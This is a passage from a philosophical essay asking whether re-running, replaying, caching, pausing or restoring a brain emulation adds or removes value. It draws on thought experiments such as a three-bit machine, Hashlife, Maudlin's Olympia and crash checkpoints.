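*Reasons, Persons, and Physics* (2021) contains nearly the opposite argument. If consciousness results from physical processes, two people in distant places could in principle have the same self-consciousness. Anyone who denies this can say that consciousness isn't reducible to physical processes, or that it depends on which particles make up a person. The view about particles would make runs in series different from runs in parallel, because two computers have no particles in common, whereas Monday's and Tuesday's runs on the same computer use mostly the same atoms. Still, this would affect who has Tuesday's experience, and it isn't obvious why it should affect how good that experience is.

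### Does the order change the value or only the decision?

When the runs happen in sequence rather than in parallel, Monday's run can cause Tuesday's, the programmers can learn from Monday's run what Tuesday's will contain, and by Tuesday they can no longer prevent Monday's.

Suppose the programmers run Alice again because Monday's run went well. On linear counting, the two runs are worth 20 in total, and would be worth the same if a coin toss had led to the second. The causal link matters to someone deciding on Monday whether to start, because starting will bring about both runs, but it doesn't make either life better or worse.

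Knowing how the first run went can help programmers decide whether to repeat it. Suppose that, before Monday, Alice's simulated life is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10. Two parallel runs are then equally likely to be worth 20 or −20, so their expected value is 0. If the programmers run her life once and repeat it only if it was good, they get either 20 or −10, for an expected value of 5. This is a strong practical reason to prefer running simulations in series, but the gain comes from avoiding a bad second run. A good second run is worth the same whether or not anyone knew what to expect. If repeats add no value or harm, looking first gains nothing, because the outcome is 10 or −10 either way. Kent's thought experiment excludes this advantage because nobody observes the emulations.

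By Tuesday, the first run has already happened, so the programmers can choose only between one run and two. The fixed past makes no other difference. Supporters of futility and of linear counting disagree about whether the second run is worth having, but they would disagree just as much if both runs were still in the future.

### Can every run wait for the next one?

Replication futility has a puzzling consequence for planned runs, which Kent doesn't discuss. If one run provides all the value, the programmers can skip any planned run without losing value, as long as another will follow.

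Suppose they plan to run Alice's happy life once a day from Monday to Friday. On Monday they reason that Tuesday's run will provide the full 10, so they leave the computer off. They reason the same way each day until Friday, when no later run remains, and then they run her. On futility, this plan is sensible because it gains 10 and saves the cost of four runs.

Waiting until Friday becomes less sensible if the computer might fail. With a 1% chance of permanent failure each night, waiting reduces the expected value from 10 to about 9.6, so the programmers should run Alice on Monday and cancel the rest. Poor communication is a bigger danger. If a different programmer is in charge each day, the first four may rely on somebody later, while Friday's programmer assumes that somebody has already run Alice, so she never runs. The same can happen with parallel runs if five programmers at five computers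 each rely on the others.

The puzzle is hardest if the computer will last forever and the schedule has no final day. Every day, the programmers can truthfully say that skipping that day's run loses nothing as long as they run Alice later. If they skip every run for this reason, they lose the whole 10, although no single decision lost anything. They can avoid this by choosing a whole schedule instead of deciding one day at a time, since any schedule with at least one run is better than a schedule with none. So defenders of futility can't judge each run separately, but the puzzle doesn't refute their view.

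Linear counting avoids the problem for any finite schedule, because each skipped run lowers the total by 10. But an endless schedule is worth an infinite amount with or without Monday's run. As Wilkinson explains in *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe*, standard theories that add up value can't compare outcomes when the totals are infinite.

One remedy, called expansionism, is to add up value in order of its position in space and time and see which running total stays ahead. On linear counting, the full schedule gives 10, 20, 30 and so on, while skipping Monday gives 0, 10, 20 and so on. Skipping is worse because its total always stays 10 behind. On futility, the two totals are equal from Tuesday onward, so skipping Monday alone loses nothing. *Infinite, invariant, impartial consequentialism* objects to expansionism on the grounds that, under relativity, observers moving at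 different speeds can put the same events in different orders. This would be a problem for runs spread across distant computers, but not for runs on one computer, which have a fixed order.

### Two runs or one slow run?

The programmers could also use two hours of computer time to run one hour of Alice's life at half speed. The computer would pass through the same states, but each step would take twice as long. Alice couldn't notice, because her thoughts and her simulated surroundings would slow down together.

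Whether this does as much good as two ordinary runs depends on how we measure the length of an experience. Felt duration is how long an experience seems to last, and objective duration is how long it lasts by the clock. Mogensen, in *Welfare and Felt Duration*, measures objective duration by the sufferer's own clock, which gives the same answer for all observers. Alice's run therefore counts as one hour long, even though the fast-moving observer times it at 1.15 hours.

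If an ordinary one-hour run is worth 10, these are the possible totals:

| What the computer runs | Linear counting, felt duration | Linear counting, objective duration | Futility, felt duration | Futility, objective duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run at normal speed | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Two runs at normal speed | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| One run at half speed | 10 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Two runs at double speed | 20 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

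If felt duration matters, slowing Alice down adds no value. If objective duration matters, slowing her down adds as much value as a repeat does under linear counting, and more than a repeat does under futility. The last column is particularly strange because it implies that living the hour twice adds nothing, but that the programmers can double the hour's value by slowing the clock.

Many people take such cases to show that felt duration is what matters. Mogensen examines their reasoning with an example in which tiny probes record Simone's brain activity throughout her life. After her death, programmers simulate that life at different speeds, so some runs take less than an hour and others take decades. Each run seems the same from the inside, so it is natural to think that all of them are equally good as far as Simone's experiences are concerned.

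Mogensen questions what "the same from the inside" means. To compare a fast run with a slow one, we have to decide which moments correspond. If we match them by the clock, we may be comparing Simone as a child in one run with Simone as an old woman in the other, and their experiences are very different. Matching by felt time makes the experiences the same, but only because we have already assumed that felt time is the right measure. If we allow any matching at all, a mind that remembers only the last few milliseconds could not distinguish a constant one-second pain from a two-second one, since each moment of the first can be matched with a moment twice as late in the second. That result is unacceptable, because the two-second pain is surely worse.

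Another argument is that every run performs the same computation. A Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, passes through a sequence of states, and the model doesn't specify how long each lasts. Mogensen replies that this is a limitation of the model. Real thinking takes time, so a model that leaves time out can't show that time is unimportant.

Mogensen also doubts that felt duration matters in itself. People in car accidents often say that time slowed down, and one theory is that their thoughts sped up compared with events around them. But a pain doesn't seem worse merely because other thoughts pass more quickly during it. On another theory, experience consists of separate frames, like a film, and felt duration depends on their number. But if a minute of pain is worse because it contains more frames, it is unclear how bad pain would be for a mind whose experience is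 continuous. Such a mind might have only one frame between waking and sleeping, and eight hours of pain would then be no worse than one second.

These objections weaken the case for felt duration, but they don't show that clock time is the right measure. In *Welfare and felt duration*, an earlier version of the paper, Mogensen (2023) allows that neither may matter fundamentally. The value of an experience might instead depend on some deeper property shared by runs of the same computation. Alice's half-speed run would then be worth 10, however long it took.

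*Infinite, invariant, impartial consequentialism*, by contrast, proposes that value is proportional to the volume of space and time that an experience occupies. This would double the value of the slow run. Taken literally, it might also double the value of running Alice on a computer twice the size, which is hard to believe.

Even if clock time matters, the slow run may not contain more experience. Suppose the computer runs at half speed by waiting between steps. If Alice is conscious while it waits, her experience fills two hours. If she is conscious only while the state is changing, the waiting adds gaps she can't notice, and her experience still fills only one hour. Two ordinary runs avoid this problem because the computer produces her experience for the whole two hours.

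Mogensen's example of the constant pain also bears on exact repeats. Apart from its first few milliseconds, the pain feels the same at every moment, and the mind never knows how long it has lasted. The next second therefore contains almost nothing that the first didn't. If it still makes things worse, a repeated experience can add harm even when the sufferer doesn't remember the earlier one. A defender of futility could reply that this is one unbroken pain, whereas Alice's runs are separate. But that reply implies that the programmers could remove the harm of the next second by briefly switching the mind off after the first and restarting it from the same state, even though the mind would suffer just as much.

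## Is replaying a stored run the same as running it again?

Since Tuesday's run is certain to match Monday's, the programmers could store what the computer did on Monday and read it out on Tuesday instead of computing it again. Whether anybody would then taste the peach depends on what they store and how the computer uses it.

### Caching, step by step

Programs often store the results of long calculations in a cache so that they can look them up next time. Suppose the three-bit machine has a cache, and someone asks for the final state from 101 with the inputs 1, 0, 0, 1. The cache is empty, so the machine goes through 010, 100 and 001 to reach 011, and the program stores 011 under that starting state and those inputs. When the same request comes on Tuesday, the program finds the entry and returns 011 without the machine's memory ever holding 010, 100 or 001.

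If experiences occur as a program passes through its states, Tuesday's request can't produce them, because it only retrieves a cached result. In Alice's case, such a cache would show how her life ended, but nothing would happen that corresponds to her living it.

Programmers can also save every state, in order, in a log. A replay loads these states one after another, so 010, 100, 001 and 011 appear in memory on Tuesday. But none of them produces the next, because each comes from the log.

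A third possibility is a table of single steps, which lists the next state for every combination of state and input. The three-bit machine has eight states and two possible inputs, so its table needs 16 entries. Using the full table, the machine can start in any state and take any inputs, and each state still determines the next. The table is another way of running the program, so a replay isn't suspect merely because it looks things up.

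The size of the part each table replaces also matters. A table for one type of neuron would replace the events inside each neuron of that type but leave the signals between neurons as they were. A table for a whole brain region would give the region's output without any of the activity inside it, and a table for the whole brain would leave out nearly all of the brain's activity.

### From a tortured man to random bytes

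A puzzle from an online discussion of brain emulation goes from an obvious wrong to something that looks harmless in five scenarios:

| Scenario | What happens | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| A | Kidnappers scan a man's brain, torture him, and then restore his mind and body to their earlier condition | |
| B | A computer simulates the scanned brain through ten seconds of torture, over and over | Software replaces the living brain, and the same ten seconds repeat |
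| C | The computer stores every state from B on a disk, then loads each into memory in turn | The computer reads the states instead of computing them |
| D | As in C, but with the states encrypted under a short key that somebody has lost | The bits look random, although only one key would turn them back into brain states |
| E | As in C, but encrypted with a random key as long as the data (a one-time pad) | With a suitable key, the bits could stand for any brain states |

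The puzzle's author is confident that A is wrong and that E, which amounts to writing random bytes to memory, is acceptable, but can't find a convincing place to draw the line between them.

If emulations are conscious, the first pass of the simulation in B is as bad for the victim as A. The later passes raise the questions about repetition already discussed, but a defender of replication futility can condemn B because of the first pass alone. Many people who replied to the puzzle drew the line between B and C. They thought the harm happened when the computer first worked out the states, and that moving the results around later added no more.

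E is a problem for the view that loading the states in C causes pain. The states in E are encrypted with a one-time pad, which flips each bit of the data wherever the key has a 1. The key 110 turns the state 100 into 010. But decrypting 010 with the key 011 gives 001, and other keys would give any of the other three-bit states. If loading encrypted states produced an experience, nothing in the computer's memory would make it the experience of a tortured man rather than a happy one. It's easier to believe that the loading in C, D and E produces no experience.

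However, encryption alone isn't what makes D and E harmless. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with scrambled data without unscrambling it. A simulation run this way would still produce each state from the one before, so the reason for doubting C wouldn't apply to it.

### Mixing computed and stored states

One contributor to the discussion objected that the line between computing a run and reading it from a log can be unclear. Suppose that at each step the computer randomly chooses whether to calculate the next state from the present one or load it from the log of the earlier run. The states are the same either way, so a moral distinction between rerunning and replaying would depend on a detail that nobody watching could detect.

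Another contributor pointed out that the two methods handle errors differently. If a cosmic ray flips a bit during a replay, the next stored state overwrites the error, but in a computed run the error affects what follows. An engineer could therefore tell them apart by flipping a bit on purpose. Even if nobody could tell, there would still be a fact about which method the computer used, so starting the mixed program would be like gambling with somebody else's pain.

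The mixture suggests that the difference between replaying and running again is a matter of degree. Suppose each step covers a millisecond of Alice's life and an experience requires 100 computed steps in a row. If the computer tosses a fair coin at each step to decide whether to compute or load it, the chance that it computes any given 100 steps in a row is about 1 in 10³⁰, so the mixed run contains almost no experience. If it loads only one step in a thousand, the chance is about 90%. These figures are only illustrative, and requiring an unbroken series of computed steps may be too strict, since loading a single state that matches the one the computer would have produced may not interrupt an experience at all.

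Compression makes it even harder to distinguish replaying a run from running it again. The puzzle's author estimates that a brain has 120 trillion synapses. With one byte for each and a new state every millisecond, a ten-second log would fill 1.2 million terabytes. Programmers would want a smaller file, and for a deterministic program they need to keep only the starting state and the inputs. But then the only way to play the recording is to run the program. They could also keep every thousandth state and compute the ones between. Whether playing "a recording of Alice" produces an experience may therefore depend on how the file stores the run.

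### Hashlife and the jump to the end

Caching can also unintentionally remove parts of a simulation. John Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that are either live or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. All other cells die or stay dead. These rules are enough to build a general-purpose computer, so if any program can contain Alice, some enormous pattern in Life can too.

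Bill Gosper's Hashlife, from the early 1980s, speeds up the Game of Life by reusing results. Nothing in Life can spread faster than one cell per step, so the contents of an 8 × 8 square determine what its central 4 × 4 block will look like two steps later. Hashlife computes this once, stores the result, and reuses it whenever the same square appears anywhere on the grid. It does the same for larger squares, which it builds from smaller ones. A 1,024 × 1,024 square determines its central 512 × 512 block 256 steps ahead.

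For example, three live cells in a row become a column at the next step and a row again at the step after. Once Hashlife has stored the result for an 8 × 8 square with such a row in the middle, it can go straight from row to row without producing the column in between.

In *Does a Simulation Really Need to Be Run?*, the computer scientist John Regehr argues that conscious beings in Life could not notice that Hashlife was running their universe. Hashlife leaves the rules of that universe unchanged, so it seems their experience can't change either. Regehr then imagines a simulated universe that provably winds down to a known final state, and asks whether the programmers could simply replace the first state with the last. He thinks this would differ from Hashlife only in degree, so either Hashlife is not a valid way to simulate conscious beings, or perhaps nobody needs to run the simulation.

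But Alice's inability to notice a gap in her experience is weak evidence that there was none. If Hashlife skips the 256 steps in which she eats the peach, the state it reaches still contains her memory of enjoying the taste, whether or not anything happened that corresponds to her enjoying it.

The jump to the end is also less like Hashlife than Regehr suggests. In the version of the three-bit machine where the new bit is always 0, all eight starting states lead to 000 within three steps. A program that writes 000 immediately does the same thing for each of them, so nothing it does corresponds to one history more than another. Likewise, a universe containing Alice and a universe containing only Bob could end in the same cold, empty state. Hashlife's shortcuts, by contrast, reuse calculations it made earlier for exactly the same patterns. One of Regehr's readers noted that skipping to the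 end doesn't show what happened in between, and another noted that some systems allow no such shortcut.

If the programmers used Hashlife and kept Monday's cache, an exact re-run on Tuesday might need little more than a lookup. If the grid contained two identical Alices in identical surroundings, Hashlife could do the work for one and use the result for both. So if experience requires fresh computation, a technique meant only to save time would remove the second Alice's experiences without changing the output. Programmers who wanted a happy repeat to count would then have to turn the cache off.

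### Can idle machinery make the difference?

The usual argument that a replay isn't a computation is that it would have gone the same way whatever the inputs. Bostrom's test of independence also depends on what a process would have done in other circumstances. Standish (2016), in *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited*, shows how this can matter with two programs, one that combines two bits with AND and another that combines them with OR. When the bits are equal, both programs pass through the same states, but they are different computations because they would diverge if the bits differed.

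In *Computation and Consciousness*, Maudlin (1989) argued that this creates a contradiction for anyone who thinks that computation explains consciousness. He considers three claims:

- **Supervenience:** what a system is physically doing at a given time determines its experience at that time, so an object that has no interaction with the system can't affect the experience.
- **Sufficiency:** for any type of experience, there is a program that produces it in every machine that runs the program through the right steps.
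- **Necessity:** a system can have the experience only if it is performing some nontrivial computation.

Maudlin imagines an ordinary computer called Klara and a much simpler machine called Olympia. If Klara were the three-bit machine, Olympia would just write 010, 100, 001 and 011 from a fixed list. According to the necessity claim, writing from a list is too trivial to produce an experience.

Maudlin then attaches a copy of Klara to every step of Olympia's list, with each copy already in the state that belongs to that step. If anything departs from the list, that step's copy takes over and continues correctly. The combined machine would respond to any change just as Klara would, so by the sufficiency claim it should be conscious. But nothing departs from the list, so none of the copies ever moves. Disconnecting them would leave Olympia's motions unchanged but make it only a replay again,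 so the experience should vanish. By the supervenience claim, however, it can't vanish, because the disconnected copies weren't doing anything.

Maudlin concludes that no acceptable computational theory of consciousness is possible. His argument doesn't depend on what Olympia is made of. He says that, for all he knows, pulses of water in pipes could produce a toothache just as well as impulses in neurons.

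People who think Alice's program makes her conscious have to answer this argument. They can give up the necessity claim and allow that a replay is conscious too, in which case replaying a happy life might be as good as running it again. If they give up supervenience, idle parts can matter to whether a system is conscious. Most replies instead deny that Olympia, with all her copies attached, performs the right computation.

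In *Conscious Computations*, Hardcastle argues that Maudlin misunderstands the difference between an algorithm for computing a function and the actual computations. Standish reports that Colin Klein classes Olympia as an "oracle machine", which gets its answers from an outside source. Olympia's list is the output of a computation that Klara has already done, so Klein doubts that Olympia is the kind of computer that could be conscious.

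*The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics* (2007) suggests that a machine with its backup parts disconnected may still perform a rich enough computation if it checks at every step whether its activity is still correct, while a machine that only displays the right activity does not. This makes the disconnected parts less important. But the checking needs to do more than compare each state with a list, because it would be odd if a recording became a mind when someone added a device that stops it if a bit is wrong.

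*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* offers a more convincing condition. What a system would have done matters only if the parts that would have done it also help produce what actually happens. The paper's example is in effect a two-bit version of the three-bit machine. Both bits are in use at every step, so changing either one would interfere with a part that was already at work. Olympia's copies do nothing during the actual run, so they don't count. On this view, Olympia isn't conscious whether or not her copies are connected, which removes the contradiction.

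The three-bit machine satisfies this condition. Its rule covers four cases, since the dropped bit and the input can each be 0 or 1, and the four steps of Monday's run use each case once. If the third input had been 1 instead of 0, the machine would have used the same case as at the first step.

This gives a good reason to distinguish a re-run from a replay, but it leaves a problem about parts that stay inactive. Campero and colleagues note that an artificial neuron can carry information by not firing, just as a 0 does in a list of numbers, and that integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to a system's causal structure, counts inactive elements. Suppose one region of Alice's emulated brain is silent throughout Monday's run, and its silence doesn't affect any other region. Deleting it would leave the run unchanged, so it seems as idle as Olympia's copies. By the same reasoning,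 the programmers could delete every branch of the program that Monday's inputs never reach, then keep simplifying the rest for those inputs until only a list of states remained. Alice presumably disappears by the time the program no longer uses each state to produce the next, but it isn't clear that every earlier deletion is harmless.

An argument by Bruno Marchal shows that being active isn't enough either. In Standish's account, Marchal imagines artificial neurons in a glass plate that signal to one another with light. Somebody films them, cuts the links between them, and projects the film back onto the plate so that each neuron lights up at the right moment. Every neuron is still active, but none affects any other. Standish thinks the experience belongs only to the original computation, because replaying the film doesn't change the original conscious moment. He is right that it doesn't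 change that moment, but the replay might still have one of its own. The cut links are a better reason to think it doesn't.

### The Repetition theorem and the copying head

Salom (2020), in *The hard problem and the measurement problem*, argues that if classical physics can explain consciousness, copying a log must be as good as computing it again. The argument is a chain of "theorems", although Salom puts "proof" in quotation marks because the subject isn't mathematical. The fourth, the Repetition theorem, is that if a conscious system starts again from the same state and goes through the same changes with the same stimuli, the same experience arises each time. Salom reasons that the system's physical workings produce the experience as they occur, and that an earlier run doesn't influence a later one.

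The theorem counts against the first-run version of Unification, but it is compatible with the both-times version, so it doesn't show that there are two experiences. Salom adds that the runs differ in time or place, which supporters of Unification already accept. Salom also objects that one mind with two distant bodies would need a connection between them that classical physics can't provide, but Tappenden's account doesn't require one. The theorem also doesn't settle whether a second experience would add any value.

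Salom moves from re-runs to copies by imagining a wooden machine that presses symbols into sand. It simulates an android called Data who slams a finger in a door. The machine writes each new state in a fresh row, so the sand holds a complete log. It then runs the program again further down the beach, and by the Repetition theorem Data feels the pain again.

Salom now changes the part that reads and writes, the head, in stages:

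1. The head works out each new row from the matching row of the first run, instead of from the row it has just written. The two rows are identical, so this seems to make no difference.
2. Before it calculates each symbol, the head also looks up the answer in the first run and gets the right stamp ready. The calculation then selects a stamp that is already in place.
3. Salom disables the part that selects the stamp after the calculation. It was no longer changing anything, so the symbols come out as before.

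The head now only copies the log. If none of these changes removed the pain, this copying produces pain too, and so does writing the right enormous number on any surface. Salom takes this result as a reason to reject the assumption that classical physics can explain consciousness, not as proof that writing a number can cause pain.

The third change looks like the obvious place to object, since it removes the last trace of computation. But the first change has already done serious damage. The three-bit machine shows this if we again change Tuesday's third input from 0 to 1:

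| Step | Monday's log | Tuesday: ordinary re-run | Tuesday: each state computed from Monday's log | Tuesday: copied from Monday's log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 010 | 010 | 010 | 010 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 001 | 000 | 000 | 001 |
| 4 | 011 | 001 | 011 | 011 |

The change puts the ordinary re-run on a new course but does not affect the copy. The machine that computes from the log responds for one step and then returns to Monday's course. It computes its fourth state from Monday's third, so nothing in its own third state can affect its fourth. If Data's pain is a process in which each moment shapes the next, that process has already stopped after Salom's first change.

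Salom could reply that nobody actually changes the input, so the sand moves the same way in all three cases. But the cases differ in what actually causes each row, as well as in what would have happened with a different input. In the ordinary re-run, each of Tuesday's rows causes the next, whereas after Salom's first change, Monday's rows cause Tuesday's. So even someone who thinks only actual events matter can treat the two differently.

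Salom also points out that in Rule 110, a very simple kind of computer, a computing head reads three neighbouring symbols at a time and a copying head reads one. That small difference can decide whether thousands of rows depend on one another, and Data's mind is supposed to be in those rows. The difference may therefore matter to whether anybody feels pain, even though it seems far too small to decide that.

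Later in the paper, Salom suggests that the Repetition theorem may fail in quantum mechanics, perhaps because experience requires events whose outcomes are open until they occur. If a system were forced to repeat its earlier outcomes, those outcomes would no longer be open, and the second run would be unconscious even if the first was conscious. This would give the first-run version of Unification a physical basis. But it wouldn't support that version in Alice's case, because her computer uses a random string generated in advance for both the Monday and Tuesday runs, so neither run is conscious if Salom is right.

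### If running a program only discovers an experience

Regehr prefers a more radical answer to the puzzle about skipping ahead, based on the physicist Max Tegmark's proposal that every system mathematics can describe already exists physically. If so, a simulation lets us observe another world but has no effect on what its inhabitants experience. Contributors to online discussions of simulation have drawn the same conclusion from the view that all possible worlds are equally real. On their view, simulating somebody's pain reveals the pain without creating it, and running the program again reveals the same pain a second time.

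This means we don't have to decide whether a replay is a run, because computing Alice's life, copying it from a log and skipping it with Hashlife all add no experience.

The drawback is that Monday's run adds nothing either. If Alice's life is worth 10, that value exists whether the programmers run her a thousand times, once or never, so they have no reason to start a happy simulation for her sake or to cancel a miserable one. One of Regehr's readers accepts that it doesn't matter whether anyone runs isolated simulations. But the view is hard to confine to simulations. If our world is also a mathematical structure, a doctor who gives a patient an anaesthetic doesn't change the total amount of pain, because the world in which the patient gets no anaesthetic exists too. Another reader objected that if somebody punches you, the existence of every possible painful punch doesn't settle whether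 *this* one hurt.

A realist might reply that some experiences have more weight than others, and that running Alice increases the weight of hers. Standish describes one way to assign such weights, using an imaginary program that runs every possible program by taking turns among them. Each experience gets a share of the total. These shares don't depend on which machine does the running, so Alice's programmers can't change hers. If the realist instead chose a measure that physical runs could increase, Monday's run would matter again. But Tuesday's run would presumably increase it too, and the realist would lose the reason for dismissing repeats.

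A more modest view keeps the plausible part of realism, which is that the program's starting state and inputs determine, before anyone runs it, that Alice would enjoy the peach. The rules of chess likewise determine that a certain series of moves ends in checkmate, but nobody has lost that game until two people play it. If they play the same moves again the next day, somebody loses a second time, whereas reading out the record of the first game's moves doesn't make anyone lose.

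## What is gained or lost when an emulation is restored from a saved state?

When a machine fails, engineers usually reload the last checkpoint and continue from there. The part of Alice's life between the checkpoint and the failure may then happen twice, although nobody planned it.

If the programmers save Alice's state, stop the computer and later load that state, they have only paused her, and nothing repeats. If the computer crashes some time after the last save, they have to load the last saved state. If Alice then gets the same inputs as before, she relives the time between the save and the crash exactly. Otherwise, her life repeats only up to the first different input.

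### A day with a crash in it

Suppose a computer is simulating 24 hours of Alice's life and saves its state every four hours. It fails at hour 10, so the programmers load the state from hour 8 and supply the same inputs. The computer simulates ten hours before the crash and sixteen after it, or 26 in total. At the end, Alice remembers 24 hours and no interruption.

If each hour is worth 1, the day is worth 26 on linear counting and 24 on replication futility. It is worth 25 if repeats have half weight. The totals change if the programmers pause her instead, or if the inputs differ after the restart:

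| What happens at hour 10 | Hours executed | Linear counting | Half weight for repeats | Futility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause, then resume from hour 10 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Crash, restart from hour 8, same inputs | 26 | 26 | 25 | 24 |
| Crash, restart from hour 8, inputs differ from hour 9 | 26 | 26 | 25.5 | 25 |
| Crash, restart from hour 8, inputs differ at once | 26 | 26 | 26 | 26 |

Alice remembers 24 hours in every case. If exact repeats add no value, as futility holds, the crash adds value only if the hours she repeats go differently the second time. By Kent's argument about near-identical lives, the difference would also have to be noticeable, since a few altered pixels should leave the total value very close to that of 24 hours.

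The example assumes that the hardware failed. If a bug in the program caused the crash, an exact re-run will reach the same bug at hour 10 and crash again. An automatic restart could then send Alice through the same two hours repeatedly. After k restarts, the total would be 10 + 2k on linear counting and still 10 on futility. She could get past hour 10 only if somebody changed the program or its inputs.

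### Pausing and resuming

Most people would probably say pausing Alice does her no harm as long as somebody resumes her. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) compares survival as an emulation to regaining consciousness after a coma. It also says a mind can move from one computer to another and still get what it wants from survival.

Solé disagrees, arguing that even a temporary shutdown of all brain activity irreversibly ends the conscious experience. But Solé also mentions people who spent hours in severe hypothermia, with no pulse or brain activity, and recovered without long-term complications. In *Killed by Bad Philosophy*, Hayworth imagines a surgeon who plans to cool a patient's brain to 10°C for an hour, which stops all communication between neurons, and who expects the patient to wake up as if from an ordinary anaesthetic. Anyone who would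 have this operation to save their own life has rejected Solé's conclusion, at least in practice.

The conclusion is even harder to accept for software. An ordinary operating system halts each program many times a second to let others use the processor. If every halt ended Alice's experience for good, she couldn't survive a second of normal operation. A defender of Solé could say that only long halts end her experience, but would then need to justify whatever cutoff they chose.

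Whether pausing is harmless matters for emulations with incurable mental illnesses. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) argued that if we may not pull the plug on a human patient, we may not do it to an emulation in the same condition. He worried that this could leave us with many emulated patients who use a lot of resources and have no realistic chance of recovery (quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*). If pausing is harmless, a laboratory could save these patients' states and wait for a cure, at little more than the cost of storage. Bostrom and Shulman similarly suggest preserving the states of early AI systems so that people can later compensate them for restrictions imposed for safety.

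### The two hours before the crash

If Alice survives a pause, there is a good argument that she also survives the crash at hour 10, provided that the inputs are the same when the computer reruns the lost hours. When the restarted computer reaches hour 10 again, its memory contains exactly the bits it contained when it failed. If the programmers had instead saved her state just before the failure and loaded it two hours later, the same machine would have held the same bits at the same moment. The only difference is that the computer recalculated them from hour 8 instead of reading them from a disk. On this argument, Alice lived two hours twice but lost nothing in the crash.

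The obvious reply is that the cause of those bits matters. A state saved at hour 10 would have been produced by the Alice who was running when the machine failed. The recalculated state does not depend on her last two hours, and would have been the same if the machine had failed at hour 9. So nothing she thought during the first run of those hours had any effect on the Alice who finished the day.

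*My attitude towards death*, an online essay, distinguishes caring about continuity from caring about how similar your successor is to you. An exact re-run gives Alice a perfectly similar successor, so if similarity is what matters, she has nothing to regret. Karnofsky, in *What counts as death*, doesn't mind losing continuity of consciousness either, and would regard being vaporised and copied elsewhere as a form of teleportation. But according to *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), some supporters of emulation believe every branch immediately becomes a distinct person whose termination is a death. On that view, if the restart counts as a new branch, the Alice who first reached hour 10 has died.

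It is hard to say how bad such a death would be. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, distinguish the view that death is bad in itself from the view that it is bad only because of the life it prevents. They worry that economic pressure could lead companies to erase and replace digital minds very often, causing enormous numbers of deaths. In Alice's case, somebody lives every hour of the day, so no life is missing from the total. If death is also bad in itself, each crash does further harm. Suppose that harm cancels out three good hours. On linear counting, the day is then worth 26 − 3 = 23, less than a day with no crash.

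### When the day goes differently

Now suppose Alice's computer isn't isolated, and a visitor talked to her between hours 9 and 10. Nobody recorded the conversation, and the visitor has gone home. After the restart, Alice spends that hour reading. The conversation took place, but she doesn't remember it and the computer can't reconstruct her side of it.

*Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* (Schwitzgebel, 2026) describes a larger loss of the same kind. Shriya, a conscious AI with a robot body, dies in a parachuting accident, and a new body receives a backup from five months earlier. She feels as if she fell asleep in March and woke up in August, and she has to take her knitting course again. Schwitzgebel compares this to a video game character returning to a save point. If the last backup were ten years old, or came from when Shriya was five, the accident would seem much more like a death,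 so he suggests that death might be a matter of degree. In *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg likewise told Live Science that emulations could have "partial deaths" that seem less bad than ordinary ones.

The loss depends on how much the restored person ends up differing from the one who stopped. The backup's age is a good measure of that loss for Shriya, because nobody can repeat the world she lived in, but a poor one for a recorded simulation like Alice's. If programmers restored Alice from a ten-year-old state and gave her the same ten years of inputs, she would end up exactly as she was before the crash.

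Schwitzgebel asks whether Shriya, restored from a March backup, must give lectures that she promised in July before the restoration, or go to prison for a crime she committed that month. She could object that if somebody had installed the backup in a second body in March, nobody would blame her for what the first body did in July. A reader of the essay replies that people who don't mind losing a few months could then commit crimes and escape punishment by restoring themselves. An exact re-run would raise neither problem, because Shriya would make the promise and commit the crime again.

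For software like Alice, there may be little difference between dying a small death and forgetting a conversation. The programmers could clear the computer's memory and load the whole checkpoint, which sounds like deleting Alice and starting an earlier version of her. Or they could change only the bits that differ, which sounds like making her forget. To take the three-bit machine from 011 back to 010, we can load all three bits or just flip the last one, and the result is the same.

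Hanson (2016) predicts in *The Age of Em* that emulations will think of such endings as forgetting. He expects most of their work to be done by "spurs", copies that start at the beginning of a working day and retire or end by its close. In the talk *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?*, he contrasts a short-lived copy that thinks it is about to die with one that thinks it just won't remember this part. He expects the second attitude to win because it helps emulations get along. But its usefulness doesn't show that it is true. Spurs also know what will happen to them, whereas Alice had no warning of the crash.

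If Alice has only forgotten the conversation, it may still have been worth having. If experiences were worthless unless somebody remembered them, most of the working hours in Hanson's imagined society would be worthless, however much the spurs enjoyed them.

Aaronson (2013) suggests in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* that deleting an emulation is at worst like damaging property if other copies exist, but that deleting the last copy should count as murder because it deprives society of irreplaceable knowledge and experiences. By this standard, losing the conversation is a small but real loss, and losing two hours that the computer can recalculate is not. However, this reason depends on what Alice offers other people, so it doesn't protect an isolated Alice whom nobody outside will ever meet, and it can't be the only reason not to delete her.

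### Time Warp and cancelled pain

Some simulators go back to earlier states as part of their normal operation. *Does a Simulation Really Need to Be Run?* describes a method called Time Warp, which divides a simulated world among several processors and lets fast ones run ahead instead of waiting for slow ones. When a processor receives a message about something that should already have affected its part of the world, it goes back to that time and continues from there with the new information.

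For example, suppose one processor simulates Alice's house and another simulates the street. The house simulation has reached noon when a message arrives that a neighbour rang the doorbell at 11:40. The house's processor last saved its state at 11:30, so it loads that state, recalculates the next ten minutes exactly, and then adds the doorbell. Alice burned her hand on the stove at 11:50 in the first run, but in the second she is at the front door at that time and doesn't get burned. The final result is the same as if the processors had stayed in step.

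Regehr asks whether pains that a simulator cancels in this way are real experiences. If every run is conscious, it is hard to see why they wouldn't be. At 11:50 the processor was doing exactly what it would have done if no message were coming. To deny that the burn hurt, we would have to say that Alice's pain depended on a message that hadn't yet arrived. The first-run version of Unification similarly made her consciousness depend on the past, and making it depend on the future seems no more plausible.

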